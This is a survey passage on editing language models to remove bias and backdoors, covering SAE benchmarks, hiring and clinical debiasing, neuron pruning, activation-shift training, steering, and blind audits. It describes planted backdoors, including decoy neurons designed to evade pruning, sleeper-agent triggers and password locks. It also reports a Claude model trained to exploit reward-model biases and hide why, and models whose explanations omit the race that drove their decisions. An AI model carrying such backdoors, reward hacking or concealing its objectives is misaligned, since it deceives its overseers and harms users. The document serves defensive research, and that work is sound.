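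The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, who fit the stereotype, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. Removing the gender features lowered accuracy on the first group to 92.5% and raised it on the second to 84.5%. Further training raised these figures to 95.1% and 91.1%.

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement of which features are relevant. In this experiment, that judgement did as well on average as choosing features with the help of gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. It also required units that a person could interpret, which ruled out essentially all of the neurons. But the test was easy for a human judge, because the researchers had built the dataset and knew that gender was the misleading cue, and a feature for female names is clearly irrelevant to deciding who is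 a nurse. A feature for caring language would be harder to judge, since it could reflect both the job and a stereotype about women.

### Automating the judgement

Later researchers turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs, which meant doing without the human. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made only a moderate difference to how the SAEs compared. *SAEBench* (2025) leaves out the judge and ablates the $n$ features that most affect a probe for gender. This is quick, but it needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation restores:

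$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before further training.

Scores on the benchmark can be much lower than in the original experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.17 with ten features ablated and 0.35 with 500. The comparison is loose because the original experiment used SAEs at many places in the model and Chanin's test used only one.

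Chanin's main finding is that the score is a poor guide to the quality of an SAE. The score fell as SAEs received more training when 500 features were ablated, and it fell for two of four SAEs when ten were ablated. On artificial data where the true features are known, better SAEs tended to score worse when many features were ablated. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate SAEs. In the 2024 benchmark, scores rose during training on average, so the result seems to depend on the setup.

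Chanin's audit shows that the amount of bias removed by ablating an SAE's features is a poor guide to which SAE is better. This weakens claims that rest on that score, such as those in *Aligned Training* (2026). The paper's new way of training SAEs scored higher than the standard one at every level of sparsity on Pythia 160M, but on Gemma 2 2B it did so only when the SAE used more than about 110 features per token. The audit doesn't show that ablating features fails to remove bias.

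Using a language model to judge which features are relevant has had mixed results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had one model describe the eight sparse autoencoder features that a classifier used and another rank them by relevance. They tried this on three tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. Dropping low-ranked features raised AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but the third seemed to need all eight. They also found that simpler methods without a sparse autoencoder could identify spurious cues about as well.

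### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks edit one direction for race and another for gender, which avoids choosing features one at a time. They turned to this method because instructions against bias had failed in realistic settings. They had tried four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, but adding a description of Meta's company culture still raised the racial gap in interview rates from 2% to 11% in the open model Mistral Small 24B.

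The same description produced gaps of 6% to 9% in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. An employer would therefore find it hard to predict which wording would be fair.

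Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned either. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that one reason a prompt may leave bias in place is that it changes the model's attention heads very little. Between the two prompting modes it compared, the three most active heads differed by only about 0.12, and the other 1,021 hardly differed at all.

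To find the race direction, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations in each layer over texts about Black applicants and texts about White applicants. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$, and let $\sigma$ hold the standard deviation of each entry. The direction and its midpoint are

$$u = \frac{(r_+ - r_-)/\sigma}{\lVert (r_+ - r_-)/\sigma \rVert}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

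where the division by $\sigma$ is entry by entry. The edit is then

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

at every token and every layer, with the same correction for gender. If the two groups average 3 and −1 along $u$, the midpoint is 1, and every activation gets the value 1 along that direction whoever the applicant is.

The directions came from short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, but they worked on real CVs. In the four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and below 1% in most. The edit also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race, such as membership of an alumni group at Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Since the directions came from explicit signals such as names, this suggests they capture something closer to race as the model infers it.

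General ability fell only slightly in two of the models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small and 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders. The CVs were all for jobs in information technology, and most prompts had no job description. The edit is also meant for a particular kind of decision, and Karvonen and Marks do not claim that it removes race and gender from everything the model knows. MMLU would be a poor test of whether the edited model could still discuss race and gender sensibly.

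### Whether a race representation carries over

An earlier study, Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), had less success in moving an edit from one setting to another. Nguyen and Tan asked two small models to assess invented applicants for university places and jobs, with names that suggested a race. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so the preference for Black applicants that Karvonen and Marks observed is not universal. When they told Gemma not to discriminate, its bias in hiring more than doubled, and some other instructions made it reject every applicant.

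Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace to represent race. They copied the part of the activation in this subspace from one applicant to another with different qualifications. They adjusted the subspace until copying changed the decision as swapping the applicants' names did. The best subspaces correctly predicted the effect of a name swap in about 85% of cases. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan set every applicant's value in the subspace to the average.

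The bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across four racial groups, taken as the mean over sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. Averaging reduced Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 for university places and from 8.6 to 5.3 for jobs. Deleting the subspace reduced the university score to 2.6 but made the model reject every job applicant. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score of zero, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

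Averaging in the subspace from the admissions task also reduced the bias score in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. It failed when the same kind of admissions profile was written as a bulleted list, and lowered the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging in the subspace reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation reduced it almost as much, to 5.1.

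Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks got better transfer. They used larger models and edited every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. Nguyen and Tan's trained subspace also covers 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. A subspace that large, trained to change decisions, may include mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for race, as in the examples of Makelov and colleagues.

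### Where race is sometimes relevant

Deleting a concept from a model also prevents legitimate uses of it. This matters particularly in medicine, where some conditions are more common in certain groups. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) therefore tried to reduce a model's reliance on race only in tasks where race should not affect the answer.

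Researchers searched two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for SAE features that predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The best feature in the smaller model responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

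Steering with these features raised the share of patients that the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. As in the hiring study, the models' explanations never mentioned race.

Removing the bias was harder. Ablation helped when the model had to invent a patient with a given condition. For cocaine abuse, it reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% for an instruction to avoid stereotypes. But clinical work involves reading a particular patient's notes. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's stated race and compared the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" within each pair. Ablating all the race features they had found, seven in one model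 and nine in the other, left the racial gap in this difference unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it only from 0.51 to about 0.46 and from 0.18 to about 0.15 in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests and over-corrected in the fifth.

The main race feature is therefore enough to change a judgement, but the bias in realistic tasks hardly depends on it. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in those tasks race is more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, someone using SHIFT would have to decide whether a feature for a medical condition was standing in for race, and removing that feature could make the model worse at medicine.

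The descriptions such a judge would read can also be misleading. One feature was publicly described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but it activated on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

Plain instructions worked here, which also limits what can be concluded from the hiring result. Prompts are unreliable in some settings, but SAE ablation can do worse than a prompt, and neither study shows how well the affine edit would work on clinical notes.

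### Political leanings and group loyalties

Studies of political bias often begin by showing that a model can tell political positions apart. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction at layer 18 of a language model that separates Republican from Democratic text with an AUROC of 0.945. Tam also broke the direction down into SAE features and reports that the direction can steer what the model writes. But a model without a political leaning would still need to tell the parties apart to summarise a speech correctly, and steering alone doesn't show that the direction causes the model's usual leaning.

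*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much detecting a model's political position can differ from changing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a single attention head identified political position with 90% accuracy, but the researchers used 256 heads, a quarter of the total, to steer the model. This moved its English answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt. In other languages, steering made the model more likely to refuse to give a valid answer.

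The evidence on stereotypes is mixed. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who found that a few attention heads contributed disproportionately to stereotyped associations and that masking them did little harm to the model. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion about models' tendency to write more positively after "we" than after "they". They tested two versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama on 660 prompts, and measured bias as the probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones.

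Prama and colleagues ranked the connections between components by a gradient estimate of how much each affects the bias measure. They call the bias sparse, partly because removing the top 5% of connections eliminated most of the total estimated effect. But they had ranked the connections by that same estimate, so a steep fall is expected. Their tests on the bias measure itself give weaker support. In the setting they preferred, a circuit of the top 30 connections gave a bias value that differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%. Patching the top 1% of connections reduced bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2% and 10% for random connections. The patching also substantially damaged the models' grammar, common sense and ability to predict ordinary text.

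The important connections also changed with further training. After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on the works of Shakespeare, only 2% of the 300 connections that had been most important for positive writing about "we" were still in the top 300. After training designed to reduce the bias, none of the corresponding connections remained in Llama 3 8B's top 300, but 98% remained in GPT-2 Small's. A developer who had located a bias in one version of a model would therefore have to repeat the search after an update, even one unrelated to the bias.

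## Removing a backdoor by editing the model

A defender who edits a model to remove a backdoor usually can't test whether the edit worked, because they don't know the trigger, whereas someone who edits a bias out of a hiring model can test the result by swapping the names on a CV. Nearly all the evidence on backdoor removal therefore comes from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves and know the triggers.

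### What counts as removal

An edit has removed a backdoor only if the attack success rate falls to about that of a clean model, performance on inputs without the trigger stays the same, and the backdoor behaviour does not return after further training or in response to a variant of the trigger.

A model can easily score well on either attack success rate or clean performance alone. A model that writes only gibberish has an attack success rate of zero, and an unedited model has lost none of its clean performance. Attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. After the head ablations that Yu and colleagues used, Llama 2 often dropped the exact refusal sentence but still refused.

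The third measurement matters because an edit can hide a behaviour without removing it. For instance, the backdoor in the pirate-talking Llama models came back when further training removed the pirate voice. A similar problem affects unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. Variant triggers matter because fragments such as "MENT|" can set off a backdoor as reliably as the full trigger, and an edit fitted to the full trigger might leave the fragments working.

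### Deleting neurons in image classifiers

The first removal methods worked on single neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the observation that some neurons in a backdoored classifier are active when the trigger is present and dormant on clean inputs. The defender records each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than a set amount.

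Liu and colleagues tried this on the last convolutional layer of three networks, each with a different backdoor. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A speech recogniser labelled a spoken digit as the next one up when a noise pattern was present. A traffic-sign detector misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by 4%, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. Attack success dropped suddenly, after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender without the trigger can't observe that drop, so the stopping rule uses clean accuracy.

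They then designed an attack to defeat their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them dormant. When the defender prunes the network, the decoys are removed first. In the face recogniser, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In the speech recogniser, cutting attack success to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Separate backdoor neurons had therefore been a by-product of ordinary training, and an attacker could build a backdoor without them.

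Fine-pruning adds a second step, in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes neurons that clean data never activates, but those are the neurons that pruning deletes. If the attacker has forced the backdoor into neurons that clean data does activate, fine-tuning can change them. The table gives attack success rates for both kinds of attack:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
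|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. For face recognition, though, it worked no better than fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues write that the two defences work equally well against the attack with decoys, but their own result for speech doesn't fit that claim. The figures for traffic signs are high partly because the attacker's goal was easier, since any wrong answer counted as a success. Liu and colleagues also concede that an attacker might find parameters from which fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor.

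Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons by making small changes to the network's weights and biases. A neuron that is dormant on clean pictures may become active if its weights and bias grow slightly. They therefore searched for the small changes, across all neurons, that would cause the most errors on clean pictures. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size, and they gave most of the misclassified pictures the attacker's target label, although no picture contained the trigger.

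To turn this into a removal method, they give each neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. Write $w$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on clean pictures and $\odot$ for multiplication neuron by neuron. The masks minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\; b) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

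The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second favors masks that keep it accurate even under the most harmful changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ of size up to $\epsilon$. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon$ to 0.4, then deleted every neuron whose mask fell below 0.2. They did not fine-tune the network afterwards.

They compared this with other defences on six attacks against ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, giving each defence the same 500 clean pictures. These are averages over the six attacks:

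| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.5% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with larger steps nearly matched the best result on attack success, but it lowered accuracy by seven points. With so few pictures, the network lost useful features along with the backdoor. Fine-pruning left more of the backdoor in place than either kind of fine-tuning, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found. It did worst against a trigger blended into the whole picture, where 65% of attacks still succeeded.

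The method can also pick the wrong neurons. Against the blended trigger, it deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons and reduced attack success to 0.5%. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one to search for the worst disturbance, it deleted 296 neurons and left attack success at 31%. They attribute this to the stronger disturbance making too many neurons look suspicious. The best layer to prune also varied. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4%, while deleting 150 in a later layer left it at 4.4% and did more damage.

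Dormant neurons are a less promising target in language models. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, with those of the original models, and report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Deleting such a neuron would therefore probably damage other functions of the model. The *SafeSeek* search, which also learns a mask, avoided this problem in one model by finding a very small set of units to switch off.

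### Replacing whole modules

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, edited larger parts of the model, either whole attention layers or whole MLP layers. Most of their analysis used toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters. The training text was strings of words without grammar, in which each word had the same positive or negative sentiment as the one before it, except that in 3% of the strings a trigger word such as "love" switched the sentiment from positive to negative.

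They measured the backdoor as the share of the ten most likely next words that were negative. With the trigger present, the share was 0.35 in a model with two sentiments and 0.23 in one that also had neutral words. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average on text without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLP layers reduced the share to zero in both models. Replacing the first attention layer did too, but only because the output became incoherent. Replacing the second attention layer raised the share to 0.44 and 0.63. Replacing the third lowered it to 0.08 in one model and raised it to 0.50 in the other, so attention may have contributed to the backdoor in the model where the share fell. Activation patching was inconclusive because the inserted activations disrupted the models too much.

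To edit the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel replace a module with a small matrix. They collect the module's outputs on many inputs and find the principal components, the directions $a_i$ along which those outputs vary most. The replacement keeps only $r$ of these directions:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

The scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers left to choose. Suppose $a_1$ points from negative to positive sentiment and the incoming activation has a value of 2 along it. The replacement adds 3 in the positive direction if $\sigma_1 = 1.5$, or 3 in the negative direction if $\sigma_1 = -1.5$. Changing the factors can strengthen, weaken or reverse the trigger's effect. If a replacement with a few directions reproduces the backdoor, the backdoor depends on little else that the module computes.

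However, everything else the module did is lost, which matters more in a real language model than in one that only strings words together. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but the text used to collect the outputs must contain it. Lamparth and Reuel also applied the method to GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) after training it to write toxic text in response to a three-word phrase.

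They also report that constraining individual modules while a large model trains on possibly poisoned data makes it more resistant to backdoors. When the MLP layers were frozen during poisoning, the toy models still learned a backdoor elsewhere, but it was weaker, producing 60% less negative output after 50% more training.

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026) also finds that MLP layers play the main role, storing the link between trigger and behaviour, while attention mostly amplifies the trigger's signal. But it finds the link stored redundantly across many MLP layers, so disabling just one, which was enough in the toy models, would leave working copies in the others.

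### Training against a shift in the activations

Editing the activations avoids having to find every place that stores the backdoor. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at layer 9 of 32 in several backdoored models, with and without the trigger. The models had different triggers, such as "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024", and the attackers had used different methods, such as fine-tuning and poisoned human feedback. Within each model, adding the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction.

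If a backdoor amounts to a common shift, a defender can look for the shift instead of the trigger. The method alternates between two steps. The first looks for a single vector $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave on every one of $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ when added to the activations of the last few tokens in one layer:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

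Here $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ is the model's output with the vector added. The bad reply can be as short as the word "Sure", and the safe reply is a refusal. The second step holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model's parameters:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j'),\, y_j'\big)$$

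The first sum trains the model to refuse despite the shift. The second preserves its answers to $M$ ordinary prompts $x_j'$. The defender then looks for a new $\delta$ that works on the updated model and repeats both steps until performance on held-out examples is stable.

This is adversarial training, which backfired on the original sleeper agents when it searched over prompts. Searching over activations can put the model into a state like the one the trigger causes, without needing any text that produces that state. But it may also find a state that no prompt produces, in which case the training changes how the model behaves in a state the backdoor never uses.

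Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. For backdoors planted through human feedback, attack success fell from over 95% to under 1%. For a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, it fell from 47% to 0%, and they report no loss of helpfulness. The sleeper agent's backdoor was weaker from the start, so there was less to remove. The defence data for that model also came from a held-out 5% of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, and a real defender would have to use less similar examples.

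The defender has to know what kind of behaviour to prevent. Complying with harmful requests and writing insecure code are obvious candidates, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not prevent a switch into French or a hidden preference for one company's products.

Zeng and colleagues assume that ordinary safety training fails, but it sometimes worked in the later Llama replication. How much a method like this adds therefore depends on how well fine-tuning the same backdoored model on the same safe answers works without the vector.

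### Features shared by several backdoors

A defender would not need to guess the behaviour if different backdoors had some part of their mechanism in common. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many do. For each backdoor $b$, they ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and measured how much each sparse autoencoder feature $z_i$ had shifted:

$$\Delta_i^{(b)} = \text{average over triggered prompts of } \big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

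They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors: harmful compliance, the fixed reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and a password lock, where the model refuses to work unless the prompt contains a password. Five features were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of the three backdoors. Chance can't explain this overlap, since the dictionary has about 65,000 features.

Next, they steered against each feature on triggered prompts, including prompts for four backdoors they hadn't used to choose the features. The table shows the reduction in attack success. The last column gives the result for a simpler direction, the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. They computed this direction from one backdoor and applied it to the rest.

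| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 | Trigger direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98% | 89% | 98% | 16% | 56% | 80% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100% | 97% | 8% | 3% | 100% | 62% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% | 77% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
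| Wrong sentiment, weights edited directly | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% | 2% |

The table leaves out the password lock because its trigger switches normal behaviour on. Steering towards four of the five features unlocked the model without the password in 83% to 100% of cases.

Each feature affects several backdoors, but none stops them all. Feature 25828 works well on the first four and hardly at all on the two that change sentiment. Feature 33881 works better on those two but leaves "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" almost intact. A defender who didn't know which backdoor was present would not know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues report results for one feature at a time. Transfer was weakest for the attacker who edited the weights directly.

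Steering towards feature 3459 on clean prompts also produced the backdoor behaviour, giving the wrong sentiment in 89% of cases and unsafe advice in 78%. The sentiment result is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because there are only two possible labels. Steering towards the generic defection probe produced the wrong label every time, yet steering against it barely affected the real trigger.

### Whether the features reflect fine-tuning in general

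Another possible explanation is that the features Mahmoud and colleagues chose reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoors. They compared a fine-tuned model with its original on triggered prompts only, so a feature that rises by 3 only when the trigger is present gets the same score as one that fine-tuning raises by 3 on every prompt. They also trained most of the backdoored models with the same settings, and drew the prompts for two of the three source backdoors from the same collection of school mathematics problems. Both choices could produce shifts that the models share but that have nothing to do with backdoors.

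Mahmoud and colleagues do not report subtracting the shift on the same prompts without the trigger, which would be a simple correction. They also do not report a stronger control, a model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same settings. If the five features shifted in that model too, they would be signs of fine-tuning in general.

Some of their other results count against this explanation. Classifiers built on such features can partly separate triggered prompts from clean ones, which they couldn't do if the features shifted equally on all prompts. The trigger's extra text might account for some of the difference, though. The five features also hardly responded in the model that favours Israel when the date is 2027, which was also a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. If they reflected fine-tuning in general, they should have shifted there as well. They may reflect something broader than a single backdoor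 but narrower than fine-tuning in general, such as a change in how readily the model follows or refuses an instruction, which several of the planted backdoors involve.

The claim that the mechanism transfers across models also needs qualifying, because only the procedure for finding such features carries over. Each model has its own dictionary, and the dictionaries for the two larger Qwen models have only about 16,000 entries, so they have no feature 33881.

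### Blocking a backdoor while it forms

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the shared features during training, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It removes the features' directions from the activations while the model trains, which makes the model less likely to rely on them when learning the new behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the harmful-compliance backdoor had an attack success rate of 3% after CAFT, compared with 95% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. The rate was 0% instead of 100% for "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and 2% instead of 89% for unsafe advice. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the rate for unsafe advice hardly changed (29% instead of 32%), and refusal backdoors were harder to block in general.

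The ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison is the attack that installs the backdoor, so the experiment does not compare two ways of cleaning a backdoored model. CAFT would help a developer who is about to train on possibly poisoned data, but not someone who has downloaded a model that already has a backdoor. For the Gemma models, the researchers also lowered CAFT's learning rate to a tenth of their usual value. A lower rate would by itself slow the learning of a backdoor, and it is unclear whether the ordinary runs also used it.

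The paper measures clean performance with MMLU, a test with four possible answers per question. Average scores after CAFT and after ordinary fine-tuning were similar in all five models listed, which don't include Qwen3-8B, the model with the most striking reductions. In Qwen3 14B and 32B, both scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could not have detected any damage. MMLU also tests what a model already knew, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with CAFT still learned the harmless part of its fine-tuning data. This matters because a method that simply made learning harder would prevent backdoors too.

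### Steering sixteen finished models

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) covers the case where someone has downloaded a finished model and wants to switch off any backdoor while using it. Its example is the "abliterated" model, an open model from which someone has removed the direction that makes it refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Removing the direction changes the model's weights, so a difference from the original weights isn't by itself a sign of a backdoor.

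Researchers steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They derived one direction from the six questions that Anthropic had published with its defection probes, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

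These results agree with the steering results of Mahmoud and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both papers, a direction from generic questions works badly and a direction from a real trigger works better. Mahmoud and colleagues also found no single feature that worked on everything. The random directions in *Ghost Hunt* are a useful comparison, because pushing a model hard in almost any direction can stop it from producing a particular reply. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their features with other meaningful directions but not with random ones, so it is hard to say how much of a 98% reduction comes from the choice of feature.

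Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single token. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of sending the text off course, a one-token answer goes wrong 1% of the time, but a 200-token answer goes wrong 87% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{200}$). Measuring clean performance therefore requires a test in which the model writes long answers.

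### Planting a known backdoor to find an unknown one

If the best directions come from a trigger, a defender can create one by planting a second backdoor. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the direction from one backdoor's trigger reduced attack success for the refusal backdoor by 77%, although the two backdoors were in separate copies of the model. *Backdoor Collapse* plants known backdoors in the suspect model itself. It reports that the unknown backdoor then clusters with the known ones in the model's activations, so further fine-tuning can target them together. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors* trains a different backdoor into each of several copies of the suspect model and compares each copy before and after. It treats the changes common to every copy as a signature of backdoors, which it uses to break the link between trigger and behaviour.

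Neither approach needs the original trigger or a clean version of the model, though a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would again help to separate the changes caused by a backdoor from those caused by training in general. Both approaches depend on the attacker's backdoor resembling the defender's, and it may not. In the model that favours Israel in 2027, Mahmoud and colleagues found only two features that reliably controlled its behaviour, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A defender who had planted backdoors for refusals and harmful compliance would have had no reason to look at either feature.

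## Audits in which the investigators do not know what is hidden

Researchers who plant a backdoor and then test a detector on it know what they are looking for, and many use that knowledge to choose a layer or feature. A blind auditing game removes this advantage. A red team trains a flaw into a model and gives the model to a blue team, which has limited time to work out what the flaw is.

Auditing a model without knowing what is hidden is harder than finding the mechanism behind a known trigger, because the investigators have to think of the right hypothesis before they can test it. They also find many oddities that nobody planted and must decide which ones matter.

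### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a separate network that scores replies roughly as human judges would. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such a network's mistakes. They began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and never to admit why. The finished model also acted on the other five, so it had apparently learned a general rule, to do whatever reward models are said to like. (Kocher and colleagues tested their model-diffing method on a Llama model of the same design.)

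Four teams investigated the model. Three of them also had a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the underlying cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Of the four teams, only the three with the data succeeded. They found the invented documents, and could then get the full list by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about reward models. The teams also differed in how much access they had to the model, so the game can't show exactly how much the data contributed.

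### How SAE features led to the documents

One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). According to Anthropic's summary under the same title (2025), the team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that activated. One feature activated most strongly on training passages about reward model biases.

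This seemed to show that the SAE had extracted knowledge the model would not state. But the researchers later used the same sentence as the query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to the query, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so they could be matched without looking inside the model.

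The two methods gave different results when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching for similar text found only more recipes, but the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias. Switching these features on and off showed that they contributed to the chocolate appearing, so they can be used to change the behaviour as well as to detect the bias.

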